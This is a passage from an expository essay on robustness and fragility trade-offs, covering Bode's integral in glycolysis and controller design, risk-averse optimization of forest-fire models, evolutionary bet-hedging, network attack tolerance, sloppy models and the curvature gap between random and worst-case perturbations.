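Chandra and colleagues show that any stable linear controller of the first enzyme, however clever, must have a peak in |S| of at least (z + p)/|z − p|, where p is the unstable pole and z is k/q. z reflects the initial drop in ATP, which makes fast corrections counterproductive. In the example, p is about 0.65 and z is 3, so the peak is at least 1.55. They also derive a version of Bode's integral in which frequencies well above z contribute little, so the cell must offset any reduction in |S| at some frequencies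 with increases at others within a limited range.

But the cell can reduce its fragility, rather than only move it around, by changing the pathway itself. Turning on the second feedback, with g at 1, lowers the smallest possible peak from 1.55 to 1.37. Doubling k lowers it to 1.30. The first change requires a more complex enzyme, and the second requires more enzyme or a more efficient one. Chandra and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between fragility and the resources the cell needs to run.

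To test the idea, researchers grew yeast in ethanol, which lowers the cells' levels of the enzymes for the later reactions. They then starved the cells briefly and switched them to glucose without oxygen. Some cells fluctuated before settling down, as the model predicts for a low k, while cells grown in glucose did not. No single cell kept oscillating under any condition, though other researchers have seen sustained oscillations in dense suspensions of yeast and in extracts from broken cells. The experiment supports the predicted effect of k, but it doesn't test whether the limit is unavoidable. That conclusion depends on the mathematics and on how well such a simple model represents a cell.

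### Controllers that fail when their own coefficients change

Engineers use robust control methods to design controllers that keep working even if the model of the machine is somewhat wrong. A controller is a formula with numerical coefficients, and a computer or circuit always reproduces them with some error. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) used examples from the literature to argue that robust control methods, and optimal control methods generally, can produce controllers that fail if these coefficients change by a tiny amount.

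Keel and Bhattacharyya took their first example from a textbook that Doyle co-wrote. The aim was to let the machine's gain, the strength of its response to a control signal, rise as far as possible above its expected value without causing instability. The resulting controller allowed the gain to rise to 3.5 times that value, but a fall of less than a tenth of one percent was enough to make the system unstable. A simple controller that they chose arbitrarily for comparison was far less fragile.

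Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, recalculated these results and added a controller designed for a different goal, minimizing the peak of |S|. All the controllers in the table are for the same machine, and the last column gives the percentage error that every coefficient can have at once without causing instability.

| Controller | Gain can rise to | Gain can fall to | Coefficient error tolerated |
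|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized for rising gain | 3.5 times | 0.9992 times | 0.04% |
| Same goal, calculation corrected | 3.5 times | 0.9965 times | 0.14% |
| Chosen arbitrarily | 1.25 times | 0.79 times | 11.2% |
| Optimized for a low peak in \|S\| | 1.50 times | 0.75 times | 14.2% |

Compared with the arbitrary controller, the first two controllers involve a severe trade-off, since they tolerate much larger increases in gain but only much smaller decreases in gain and much smaller coefficient errors. The last controller is better than the arbitrary one in every column, so in this case optimization improved robustness without a trade-off.

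The limit from the glycolysis model also applies to this machine, which has an unstable pole at 2 and a z of 1. Every controller for it must have a peak of at least 3. The last controller has a peak very close to 3, while the original optimized controller has one above 1,000. The choice of goal therefore caused nearly all of the original controller's fragility, though some was unavoidable.

The control theorist Pertti Mäkilä raised four objections in a 1998 reply, according to the summary of the exchange in Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1998), *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"*. He argued that the problem was already well known, that the examples were badly chosen, that engineers could fix the problem by changing the optimization goal, and that they could also fix it by changing how they implemented the controller. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with all four. *Fragility and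 robustness of the control system*, by He, Rao and colleagues, also blames the design criteria, because one of the main methods doesn't consider stability margins during design.

The table strongly supports the objection about goals. Moreira and Basilio found a milder case in another of the examples, where changing one number in the goal raised the tolerated coefficient error from 4.3% to 7.7% but lowered the largest tolerable gain from 1.81 to 1.69 times its expected value. In *Robust non-fragile LQ controllers*, Abdallah, Famularo and colleagues (2000) instead designed against errors in the controller's own gains, which had previously been an unplanned perturbation.

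The objection about implementation depends on the controller's parametrization, meaning how it is written down. The expression (s + 1)⁶ has six roots, all at −1. If an engineer multiplies it out and stores the coefficients, an error of one millionth in the last one moves every root by 0.1. If the engineer stores six separate factors instead, the same error in one factor moves only that factor's root, and only by a millionth. Both forms describe the same controller, but the first is 100,000 times as sensitive to this error. Moreira and Basilio note that, for this reason, engineers building controllers from electronic components usually prefer chains or parallel sets of simple blocks. A similar issue arises in neural networks, since different sets of weights can compute the same function.

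How fragile a controller appears also depends on how the size of a change is measured. In a magnetic suspension example, Keel and Bhattacharyya concluded that the controller could tolerate errors of only about 0.00000000000015% in its coefficients. They had divided the size of the smallest harmful change by the combined size of all the coefficients, which ranged from about 1,500 to nearly 10¹⁸. Moreira and Basilio point out that this change was an 80% cut in the smallest coefficient, which is minute only relative to the largest. When every coefficient can vary by the same percentage, the controller tolerates variations of 6.6%.

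The first example remains fragile even with a better parametrization or a better measure, because a 0.08% drop in the machine's gain makes the system unstable no matter how the engineer stores the controller. The example shows that optimizing for one kind of error can leave a system fragile to another, as the theory of highly optimized tolerance predicts. Neither the example nor Bode's integral implies that robust control must do this.

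### Beyond linear feedback

Bode's integral limits what a controller can do for a given system, but changing the system can change that limit. An X-29 with a conventional tail could have been stable, but with more drag and weight. Faster motors for its control surfaces would have let the controller spread the amplification over a wider range of frequencies. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, which lowers the smallest possible peak amplification to about 1.4.

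Advance information also relaxes the limit. A driver who sees a hill can press the accelerator before the car slows down, whereas a cruise control that measures only speed has to wait until the car slows. Chandra and colleagues give vision and hearing as biological examples, along with daily rhythms that prepare an organism for predictable changes.

Real systems are never perfectly linear. The book *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* describes extensions of Bode's work to systems with several inputs and outputs and to some nonlinear ones. Chandra and colleagues say that the nonlinear versions need more complex definitions and proofs and that many questions remain open. These results do not show that every nonlinear system has a fixed total of fragility.

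Nonlinearity can also create fragility that the integral does not measure. For example, an aircraft's control surfaces can move only so fast. In Stein's simulations of the X-29 at that limit, the aircraft follows commands up to a certain size but diverges when a command is slightly larger. An unstable system with limited control power always has such a boundary. Stein cites press reports that blamed this kind of speed limit for the 1989 crash of a prototype Saab Gripen, another unstable aircraft.

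Bode's integral does not apply to systems without feedback loops, such as a pane of tempered glass or the planted forest. A neural network that labels a picture and then stops has no such loop either, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that making it more tolerant of one perturbation must make it less tolerant of another. A network that steers a robot is part of a feedback loop, so limits of this kind can apply to the robot's movements, as they would with any other controller in its place.

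Doyle's recent comments on AI make a more modest claim than a conservation law. They appear among the participants' personal statements in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about neuroscience and AI. Doyle writes that optimal control had promised a great deal by 1975 but "failed miserably on robustness", and that robust control then largely replaced it in most engineering applications, although it was harder to learn. He calls robustness and architecture familiar problems "in a newly challenging domain".

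Doyle's proposed remedy is layered architecture, in which different layers handle different tasks, as applications, operating system and hardware do in a computer. He argues that newer mathematical methods can design the lowest layers of control even when signals arrive late and few parts are connected, and he considers their use in neuroscience and AI promising. He also says that experts have "thoroughly debunked" theories based on criticality and scale-free networks in the fields where they first became popular, including the study of wildfires and the internet. He has argued against those theories for decades, so this is one side's view of the dispute. His statement contains no theorem or experiment about neural networks, and he doesn't claim in it that making an AI system robust to one perturbation must make it fragile to another.

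## The case that modest caution removes most of the fragility

In the controller examples, changing the goal removed most of the avoidable fragility. Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer make a similar argument about the forest in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*. They accept Carlson and Doyle's model but trace its disastrous fires to the planner's indifference to risk. A planner who maximizes the average yield treats one fire of 1,000 hectares as no worse than 1,000 fires of one hectare. Newman and his co-authors propose "constrained optimization with limited deviations" (COLD), in which the planner accepts a slightly lower average yield to get far fewer large fires.

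"Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion" compares the design problem to gambling. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet. Betting everything each time gives the highest average winnings, but leaves only a 0.6% chance of having any money after ten bets. Betting a fifth of the money each time gives lower average winnings but never leads to ruin.

### A planner who dislikes large fires

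To solve the forest model exactly, Newman and colleagues replace the grid with continuous land of total area 1. If a spark burns a patch of area s and the firebreaks take up an area F, the yield is 1 − s − F. With square patches, the best size where sparks have density p is

s = (a/p)^(2/3)

Here a is the width of a firebreak as a fraction of the forest's side. If a is 0.01 and sparks are equally likely everywhere, each patch should cover 4.6% of the forest. The firebreaks then take up 9.3%, and the average yield is 86%. Where sparks are eight times rarer, the patches should be four times as large.

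The cautious planner maximizes the average of a utility function, a score for each outcome:

u(s) = (1 − s)^α/α

When α is 1, the score is the share of the forest that survives, and the planner behaves like Carlson and Doyle's. When α is below 1, each additional loss matters more than the one before. At α = −1, for example, losing half the forest scores −2, losing 90% scores −10 and losing 99% scores −100. For any negative α, losing the whole forest scores negative infinity.

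If the total area of firebreaks is fixed, the best layout now satisfies

p is proportional to s^(−3/2) × (1 − s)^(1−α)

The first factor is the original solution. The second hardly affects small patches but strongly discourages large ones. At α = −3, it is 0.96 for a patch covering 1% of the forest and 1/16 for a patch covering half. So if both planners treat small fires alike, the cautious one accepts a patch covering half the forest only where sparks are 16 times rarer than the original planner would require. If sparks follow a Gaussian distribution, fires that burn half the forest are about 23% as common under the cautious planner as under the original one, and fires that burn 90% are about 0.25% as common.

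This caution reduces the average yield only slightly on a grid of 128 by 128 sites with Gaussian sparks. The average yield is 0.904 at α = 1, 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5, so even the most cautious of these planners loses less than 2% of it. The loss is small because the average yield is nearly flat around its maximum. The layout that maximizes the average yield does not minimize the size of the largest fire, so a small change in the layout can reduce that size considerably.

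### The three hazards again

The same approach works in the example with three hazards, where the planner divides one unit of resource and the loss from each hazard is 1 divided by the resource assigned to it. A planner who minimizes the average squared loss gives each hazard a share proportional to the cube root of its probability, instead of the square root. The rare hazard's share rises from 7% to 13%, and most of the increase comes from the common hazard's share. Minimizing the average cubed loss shifts more of the resource in the same direction.

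| Planner minimizes | Expected loss | Largest single loss | Expected loss if probabilities are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.82 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Average squared loss | 1.92 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Average cubed loss | 2.06 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Largest loss (even split) | 3.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Squaring the loss raises the expected loss by about 6%. That gives up 9% of what tuning had gained over the even split but removes 57% of the extra damage that tuning had allowed the rare hazard to do. This is a good exchange, but it reduces the trade-off among hazards without eliminating it, since the rare hazard still does 2.5 times as much damage as under the even split.

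A modest error in the estimated probabilities is enough for the cautious planner to come out ahead. If the rare hazard is more likely than the expected 1%, and the common one correspondingly less likely, the cautious division has a lower expected loss than the original once the rare hazard's probability exceeds about 2.7%. It remains better than the even split until that probability reaches about 19%, compared with 11% for the original division.

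### Backing off from the peak

Carlson and Doyle had already proposed a simpler kind of caution in their 1998 paper, where they write that engineers often "simply back off from the peak yield". In the forest, this means planting fewer trees than the number that maximizes the average yield. In their example, they stopped planting before the forest reached its peak. Where sparks are most common, many of its trees stand alone in a checkerboard pattern.

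Adding a third gap makes the row of eleven sites much less fragile without lowering its yield. With two gaps, the yield is 0.60, but it falls to 0.43 if a tree grows in one of them. With three gaps, the row has eight trees instead of nine, in four patches of two, and the yield is exactly the same because smaller fires make up for the missing tree. If a tree grows in one of these gaps, the yield falls only to 0.55. The row with three gaps also does better if two sparks land instead of one, yielding 0.49 against 0.43. The third gap leaves the yield unchanged only because the row is so short that two layouts happen to tie.

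Unlike the utility function, this method doesn't require the planner to decide how bad each size of fire would be. The planner still has to choose which extra land to leave empty, and a gap in the wrong place protects very little.

### Many owners instead of one planner

Fragility can also fall without anyone intending to be cautious. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and colleagues divide a model forest of 128 by 128 sites into equal square plots, each with its own owner, and vary the number of owners from one to 16,384. Each owner tries to maximize their plot's yield minus the cost of planting. Lightning is most common in one corner. The owners keep replanting in response to one another until the layout approximates a Nash equilibrium, in which no owner could do better by changing only their own plot.

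Selfish owners plant too many trees when their plots are very small. A single planner with a row of 10,000 sites and no planting costs would leave a gap about every hundred sites, and trees would survive on about 98% of the row. If each site had a different owner, at most one owner would leave a site empty, because a tree with any chance of survival is better for its owner than no tree. The average yield would then be at most 50%.

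Owners of larger plots behave differently. A single planner puts most of the firebreaks in the corner where lightning is common. With four owners, the three outside that corner build their own firebreaks because they can't rely on the fourth to contain fires. Neighbours also build firebreaks that protect them both. With 16 owners, the firebreaks are spread almost evenly and have little to do with where lightning usually strikes.

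To test fragility, Vorobeychik and colleagues moved the centre of the lightning to random places and averaged the results over 30 to 80 trials. Forests with 16 to 1,024 owners were much less fragile to this change than the single planner's forest. When planting was free, total yield stayed fairly close to the optimum with fewer than 256 owners, then dropped steeply and was almost zero with 4,096. The smaller loss with 1,024 owners may therefore partly reflect a lower starting yield, so the best evidence comes from the forests with 16 and 64 owners, which combined high yields with low fragility.

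But under the expected lightning, the largest fires became larger as the number of owners grew, with the size that only 10% of fires exceed rising in every setting studied. COLD, by contrast, makes the largest fires smaller because it targets them directly. Dividing the forest makes it less dependent on a forecast of where lightning will strike, but fires are worse when the forecast is right.

### What caution leaves exposed

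Caution about known hazards helps against an unforeseen one only if the same protection happens to work against it. A COLD forest has smaller patches, which limits the damage from any fire, but an insect that can fly across firebreaks could destroy every patch.

Newman and colleagues also did not test whether COLD forests withstand misplaced sparks or missing firebreaks. They conjectured that the forests would, because the largest patches are smaller and so is the patch that forms when two of them merge. Part of this follows from arithmetic, since the average fire can't be larger than the largest patch wherever the sparks land, so shrinking that patch reduces the maximum average damage. Doyle and Carlson make the same point about their resource model, where wrong probabilities can increase the average loss by at most about the size of the largest event.

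A lower ceiling on damage doesn't guarantee a better result after every change. In the three-hazard example, squaring the loss raises the common hazard's damage from 1.42 to 1.69, so the cautious division does worse if that hazard turns out to be even more common than expected. In a COLD forest, a missing firebreak could also lead to more damage where sparks are frequent, if the patches there were enlarged to free up firebreaks for use elsewhere.

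Caution sacrifices little average performance on the grid, but Newman and colleagues concede that it could sacrifice more where firebreaks are expensive or in Doyle and Carlson's resource model. In the three-hazard example, minimizing the squared loss raises the expected loss by 6% if doubling the resource halves the loss, and by 14% if doubling it cuts the loss to a quarter. In the second case, the largest loss still falls from 57 to 25.

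### Would natural selection favour caution?

A human planner can choose to give up some yield for safety, but natural selection has no foresight. Newman and colleagues suggest that evolution might maximize yield, though more cautious designs might prevail in the long run. The outcome depends partly on whether a catastrophe strikes individuals separately or a whole population at once.

*Risk management in biological evolution* (Wagner, 2003) models two types of asexual organism, one of them protected against a rare catastrophe but slower to reproduce. If catastrophes strike individuals separately, the protected type spreads in a large population whenever the protection prevents more deaths than births. Protection that reduces growth by 1% can persist if about 1.1% of individuals face the catastrophe in each generation. Most family lines would go many generations without facing it, but in a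 large population it would strike some individuals in every generation.

This shows that selection can maintain protection against rare events, but not that it favours caution in the COLD sense, which requires giving up some of the average. The protected type wins because its average growth is higher, so a planner who cared only about the average would choose the same protection.

Natural selection can favour such caution when good and bad years affect a whole population together. Growth multiplies across generations, so a year that kills everyone erases all earlier gains. The usual measure of long-term growth is therefore the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n generations' growth rates. Maximizing it is equivalent to maximizing the COLD utility function with α close to zero, which is less cautious than the values of −3 and −5 used in the forest model.

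Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulate a species that can divide its offspring between two habitats. In the first, the population grows by 20% in an average of two generations out of three and shrinks by 30% in the rest. In the second, it always shrinks by 2%. Putting all the offspring in the first habitat gives the highest average growth, but putting about 80% there gives the highest geometric mean. Populations that divided their offspring also had a better chance of surviving. But the best division depended on how many generations the simulation covered, and in other simulations a higher geometric mean did not always mean a better chance of survival.

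When catastrophes are very rare, a population may also lose a protection that slows its growth in normal times before the next catastrophe comes. The bacterium *E. coli* can feed on a sugar called ribose, but this ability slows its growth by 1–2% when other food is plentiful. Wagner calculates that a population of 30 million would take about 2,800 generations to lose the ability completely. If ribose became the only food once every 2,500 generations, some bacteria would still be able to use it, and their descendants would take over. If the intervals were much longer, the ability could disappear before it was needed again.

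Whether caution evolves also depends on population size. *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* (2007) gives conditions under which selection favours bet-hedging, in which organisms spread their risks but do somewhat worse under normal conditions. For selection to favour it by 100 to 1, the population size multiplied by the rate at which the rare conditions arise must exceed 10, among other requirements. A small population may therefore never evolve protection that a large one would keep.

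Bacteria have evolved bet-hedging in the laboratory. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* describes an experiment by Beaumont and colleagues in which two types that switched randomly between forms arose and spread from small numbers among bacteria that did not switch. The researchers attributed this to the experiment's rules, which favored new forms and repeatedly cut the population to a small number. They argued that these cuts cancelled the disadvantage of producing offspring unsuited to current conditions. The review describes this explanation as plausible but unproven. If it is right, the bacteria evolved caution in a setting where caution had almost no disadvantage.

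## The case that the gap appears without any tuning

Tuning may not be needed to explain why systems withstand random perturbations better than directed ones. In most systems, some parts matter far more than others. A random perturbation mostly hits parts that matter little, while a directed one can hit those that matter most. If that is enough to produce a gap, finding one in a tuned system is not evidence that tuning caused it.

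### Self-organized criticality

The best-known theory of large losses without tuning, self-organized criticality, is older than HOT. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed it in 1987, using a model of a sandpile. In the version that Marković and Gros describe, grains land one at a time on random squares of a grid. A square that collects four grains passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains leave the pile only over the edge of the grid. Sand accumulates when the pile is low because avalanches soon stop, but when the pile is high they reach the edge and carry sand away. The pile settles at an intermediate height, where a single grain can start an avalanche of almost any size, and the sizes roughly follow a power law.

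Unlike Carlson and Doyle's forest, the sandpile has no planner, and the grain that starts a huge avalanche is no different from any other. The power laws are often only approximate. Marković and Gros plot the sizes of earthquakes, solar flares, wildfires and computer files, and none follows a power law over its whole range. Even in the simulated sandpile, the exponents that fit large avalanches do not fit small ones.

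Self-organized criticality explains why ordinary perturbations sometimes cause enormous losses. It was not meant to explain why targeted perturbations do more harm than random ones, a difference researchers have studied more directly in networks.

### Removing the hubs of a network

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two kinds of computer-generated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the random network, links join randomly chosen pairs of nodes, so most nodes have close to the average of four links. The hub network grows one node at a time, and each new node links to two existing ones, favouring those that already have many links. As a result, the number of nodes with k links falls in proportion to 1/k³. About 100 of its nodes have 20 or more links, and the largest hub has around 200. In the random network, a given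 node has about one chance in 100 million of having 20 or more.

Albert and colleagues removed nodes either at random or starting with the best-connected. Randomly removing 5% of the nodes left the average distance between nodes in the hub network unchanged, while removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. After random removal of 18%, about 8,000 of the remaining 8,200 nodes still formed a single cluster, but removing the best-connected 18% broke the network into small pieces. Even random removal of 45% split off only fragments of 11 nodes or fewer.

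The random network broke up when 28% of its nodes were gone, so the hub network was more fragile to the attack. Albert and colleagues conclude that the hub network's tolerance of random failures comes "at the expense of attack survivability". This looks like the trade-off that HOT predicts, but nobody optimized the network. It grew by a rule that links new nodes to popular ones without taking failures into account.

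*Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of the field, gives a formula that explains why hubs help against random loss. If the links are otherwise random, a large network breaks up once the share of nodes lost reaches

f = 1 − 1/(⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1)

Here ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per node, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the square of each node's number of links. Squaring gives hubs a large weight, so one hub with 200 links adds as much to ⟨k²⟩ as 10,000 nodes with two links each. If the number of nodes with k links falls more slowly than 1/k³, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, and f approaches 100%. In a random network the formula reduces to f = 1 − 1/⟨k⟩, which is 75% for an average of four links.

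That figure strengthens the case that gaps are generic. Albert and colleagues describe the random network as responding similarly to random loss and to attack. But if random loss breaks it up only after about 75% of its nodes are gone, the 28% they report can apply only to attack. So even a network without hubs has a large gap between the two, because some of its nodes still have more links than others.

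*Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks* (2009) repeats the comparison with 100,000 nodes and several ways of choosing what to remove. In the results below, both networks average about 2.6 links per node, and each percentage is the share that had to be removed before the largest cluster contained only 5% of the nodes.

| What is removed | Network with hubs | Network without hubs |
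|---|---|---|
| Links at random | 90% of links | 60% of links |
| Best-connected nodes first | 3.8% of nodes | 19% of nodes |
| The same attack, counted in links | 60% of links | 60% of links |
| Random nodes that have at least two links | 29% of nodes | 43% of nodes |

The hub network is five times as fragile to the attack when damage is counted in nodes, but the two networks are equally fragile when it is counted in links, because removing one hub may destroy hundreds of links. The comparison depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation, as it did for the controllers whose coefficients varied enormously in size. The hub network still has a gap when damage is counted in links, since it survives the random loss of 60% of them. The network without hubs no longer has one in these simulations, although the theory for infinitely large networks predicts a small gap, with thresholds of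 62% for random loss and 50% for attack.

The last row shows that this hub network tolerates random loss largely because most of the losses are harmless. About 65% of its nodes have only one link, and removing one of them disconnects nothing else. When random removal spares these nodes, the network breaks up after losing 29% of its nodes, far fewer than under ordinary random removal.

Such gaps also appear in maps of real networks. Albert and colleagues found one in the internet, although Doyle rejects their description of it. The review describes work on the chemical reactions in cells. Removing up to 8% of the substances at random did not lengthen the average path between the others, but removing the best-connected 8% lengthened it by 500%. Food webs should hold together until about 95% of species are lost at random, but they broke up after losing about 20% when the best-connected species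 were removed first.

Cells have undergone natural selection, so these results don't show that their gaps arose without tuning. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* suggests that hubs may be common because systems need to tolerate errors, which would make hubs a product of tuning. The growth model shows that hubs can appear without that pressure, but not that they did in cells.

### Average and worst-case curvature

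A similar argument applies to any system with many adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. Suppose the loss is at a minimum, so that its slope is zero in every direction. The effect of a small change then depends on the curvature λ, which measures how quickly the loss rises as one moves away. Moving a distance r in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by λr²/2. For a system with d parameters, the Hessian matrix H gives d perpendicular directions whose effects simply add up:

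rise in loss = ½(λ₁δ₁² + λ₂δ₂² + … + λ_dδ_d²)

Here δᵢ is the distance moved along direction i. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these distances add up to r². A random change favours no direction, so each square averages r²/d, which gives

average rise = r² tr(H)/(2d)

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of all the curvatures. The most damaging change of the same length goes entirely in the direction with the largest curvature:

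worst rise = r² λmax/2

Dividing the worst rise by the average gives d·λmax/tr(H), which is the largest curvature divided by the average one. The ratio is 1 only if all the curvatures are equal, so a gap appears whenever they differ. Some process must have brought the system to a minimum, but it need not have taken any perturbations into account.

Suppose a system has a million parameters, and its loss has a curvature of 100 in 100 directions and 0.01 in the rest. The 100 steep directions contribute 10,000 to the trace and the 999,900 shallow ones contribute about the same, so the average curvature is about 0.02 and the largest is about 5,000 times that. A random change of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.0001 on average, while the worst change of that length raises it by 0.5. A random change would have to be about 70 times as long to raise the loss by 0.5 on average.

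Repeating the random test would not reveal the danger. A random change puts only about one ten-thousandth of its squared length into the steep directions, and with so many parameters this share hardly varies between trials. The chance that a random change raises the loss by more than twice the average is below one in a billion billion. Someone could run such tests for years and conclude that the system was extremely robust to changes of length 0.1, which is true of random changes but not of changes along the steep directions.

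Changes that flatten the minimum on average can have very different effects on the worst case. Each of the three flattened versions below has half the original's average curvature.

| Version | Curvatures | Average rise at length 0.1 | Worst rise at length 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 of 100, the rest 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| All halved | 100 of 50, the rest 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 5,000 |
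| Only the small ones cut | 100 of 100, the rest 0 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| Largest raised | 10 of 500, the rest 0.005 | 0.00005 | 2.5 | 50,000 |

Halving every curvature halves both the average and the worst rise in loss. Cutting only the small curvatures lowers the average rise but leaves the worst unchanged. Raising the largest curvature to 500 while lowering most of the others is a trade-off, because the average rise falls but the worst becomes five times as large as in the original. A test with random noise measures the average rise, so it would not distinguish these three changes. "Flat minimum" is therefore ambiguous unless one says whether the loss rises slowly on average or in the worst direction.

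These formulas hold only for changes small enough that the curvature stays roughly constant. The curvatures here are also invented. In a real system, such as a language model, they have to be measured.

### Sloppy models

Very unequal curvatures appear even in simple mathematics. One example is the curve y = a + bx + cx² between x = 0 and x = 1. Raising b by 1 and lowering c by 1 changes the curve's height by at most 0.25. Raising both by 1 changes it by up to 2, and the average squared change is 31 times as large, even though each coefficient moves by the same amount as before. Nobody tuned the equation to tolerate the first adjustment. The gap exists because x and x² are similar curves over this range, so a change in one coefficient can largely make up for a change in the other.

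Researchers call a model sloppy if it is highly sensitive to a few combinations of its parameters and barely affected by most others. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues tested 17 published models of biological processes, including daily rhythms, metabolism and cell division. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. For each one, the researchers calculated how much the levels of all the molecules over time would change if the parameters changed by small percentages. All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the largest curvature of this measure was more than a million times the smallest, so the parameters could change over a thousand times as much in the least sensitive direction as in the most sensitive one for the same effect. The curvatures were spread fairly evenly between the extremes on a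 logarithmic scale.

With such a spread, the gap between average and worst changes is smaller than it might seem. If a model has 48 curvatures spaced evenly in this way over a factor of a million, the largest is only about 12 times the average. The ratio cannot exceed the number of parameters, so a 48-parameter model cannot have a gap close to the one in the million-parameter example.

The sensitive directions usually involve many parameters at once. One of the 17 models uses 48 parameters to describe how rat cells respond to growth factors. Fitting it to 14 experiments left every parameter uncertain by a factor of more than 50, yet the fitted model made precise predictions, because the parameters could vary that much only in combinations whose effects cancelled out. Gutenkunst and colleagues then considered a prediction that depends on 24 of the parameters. They assumed precise measurements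 of 23 and let the remaining one vary over a thousandfold range. For about 18 of the 24 choices of that parameter, the prediction became almost useless, because the others could not change to compensate.

To test whether sloppiness comes from large differences in reaction rates and concentrations, Gutenkunst and colleagues set them all to one in the growth-factor model. The curvatures still spanned a factor of about 100,000. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on evolution having finely adjusted these values, though the list of reactions in the model is a product of evolution. Sloppiness also depends on which behaviour one measures, and it would not appear in experiments that isolated each reaction and measured its rate.

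In *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology*, Daniels, Chen and colleagues (2008) argue that sloppiness offers a "non-adaptive explanation" of why many organisms withstand mutations. They point out that models of radioactive decay, which natural selection did not shape, are also sloppy. Their main example is the network of genes that lays out the segments of a fruit fly embryo. Von Dassow and colleagues had earlier modeled this network with 48 parameters and found that about one in 200 randomly chosen sets of values produced the correct pattern.

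That is a surprisingly high success rate if all 48 parameters matter equally and independently, since each random value would need about a 90% chance of being acceptable. Daniels and colleagues explain it by counting only the sensitive directions. If the behaviour can change by at most ε, a direction with curvature λ allows a move of up to ε/√λ. The direction restricts the random changes being tested only when this limit is smaller than they are, and it then reduces the share of acceptable changes roughly in proportion. If five directions are restrictive and the other 43 hardly matter, and each of the five lets through 35% of changes, then 0.35⁵ of changes, or about one in 190, pass all five.

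Sloppiness can also make it easy to add tolerance of another perturbation. In bacteria with a daily rhythm, the protein KaiC gains and loses phosphate groups at almost the same pace between 25 and 35 degrees Celsius, although the underlying reactions should run about twice as fast at the higher temperature. Daniels and colleagues built a model with 36 parameters and found many parameter sets that fit the measurements at 25, 30 and 35 degrees. The measurements at each temperature tightly restrict only a few combinations of parameters, which leaves many others free to fit the measurements at the other temperatures. In this model, tolerating temperature changes does not use up a scarce resource like the one Doyle and Carlson's planner has to divide.

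### Fragility that depends on past hazards

Unequal importance explains why a system has weak points, but not why those weak points depend on the hazards it has faced. In the growing network, the oldest nodes tend to become hubs because they have had the most time to collect links, not because of past failures. In the tuned forest, the largest patches are where sparks used to be rare, so a planner with a different fire record would have put them somewhere else. If two similar systems have faced different hazards, and each is fragile mainly to what the other was tuned to withstand, unequal importance alone cannot explain the difference.

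The geometric argument also cannot explain why tuning sometimes makes the worst case worse. Full tempering made glass vulnerable to nickel sulfide inclusions, and optimizing a controller for rising gain made it far more fragile to coefficient errors than an arbitrary controller. The argument is compatible with all three kinds of flattening, so it does not predict which one a given tuning method will produce.

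One way to separate the explanations is to tune several copies of a system against different sets of hazards and see whether the weak points move. If they do, that is evidence for tuning, while weak points that stay the same are better explained by the system's structure. In the three-hazard model, exchanging the probabilities of the common and rare hazards also exchanges their losses, so the weak point moves to the hazard that is now rare. In the curve y = a + bx + cx², the sensitive combinations of coefficients are the same for all values of a, b and c, because they depend only on the shapes of x and x².

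## Evidence from fires, networks and engineered systems

Researchers can't regrow California's forests or rebuild the internet under a different history of hazards to see whether the weak points move, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as the sizes of past losses, maps of how a system is built, and reports of how it failed. Such evidence points to tuning only if a similar untuned system would be unlikely to produce it. It also has to show how losses change as conditions change, not just how large they have been.

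### The sizes of wildfires

If fire sizes follow a power law, a graph of the number of fires larger than each size is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The models predict very different slopes for this line.

| Model | Slope | How much rarer fires above 100 times a given size are |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organized criticality, forest version | −0.15 | 2 times |
| Doyle and Carlson's resource model | −0.5 | 10 times |
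| Tuned forest with closely spaced firebreaks | −1.5 | 1,000 times |

*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* derives the last of these slopes. In the tuned forest, the density of sparks p is proportional to s^(−3/2), where s is the best patch size. If the sparks follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the chance that one lands where the density is below p is proportional to p. The chance of a fire larger than s therefore also falls as s^(−3/2), and simulations on a 128 by 128 grid matched this result. But Newman and colleagues noted that real fires had a slope of about −1/2.

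Manning and colleagues replied that Newman's calculation is accurate only where firebreaks are close together. Where firebreaks are scarce, they preferred the resource model, which gives a slope of −1/2. They added that researchers rarely record small fires, so the data come almost entirely from large fires in places where protection is sparse. They knew of no clear data that matched the steeper slope.

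The reply needs a further assumption. In the resource model, the probability of each fire size is proportional to its −3/2 power, and the slope of the graph depends on which sizes occur. If fires come only in sizes of 1, 10, 100 and so on, those of at least 100 are 1,000 times rarer than those of at least 1, which is a slope of −3/2. If every whole number is a possible size, they are only about 13 times rarer, and the slope approaches −1/2 for large fires. A single optimized system can leave wide gaps between its sizes, so Manning and colleagues suggest that real records mix fires from many systems, each optimized separately. This is plausible, but it makes optimization compatible with both slopes, so finding either one is weak evidence for optimization.

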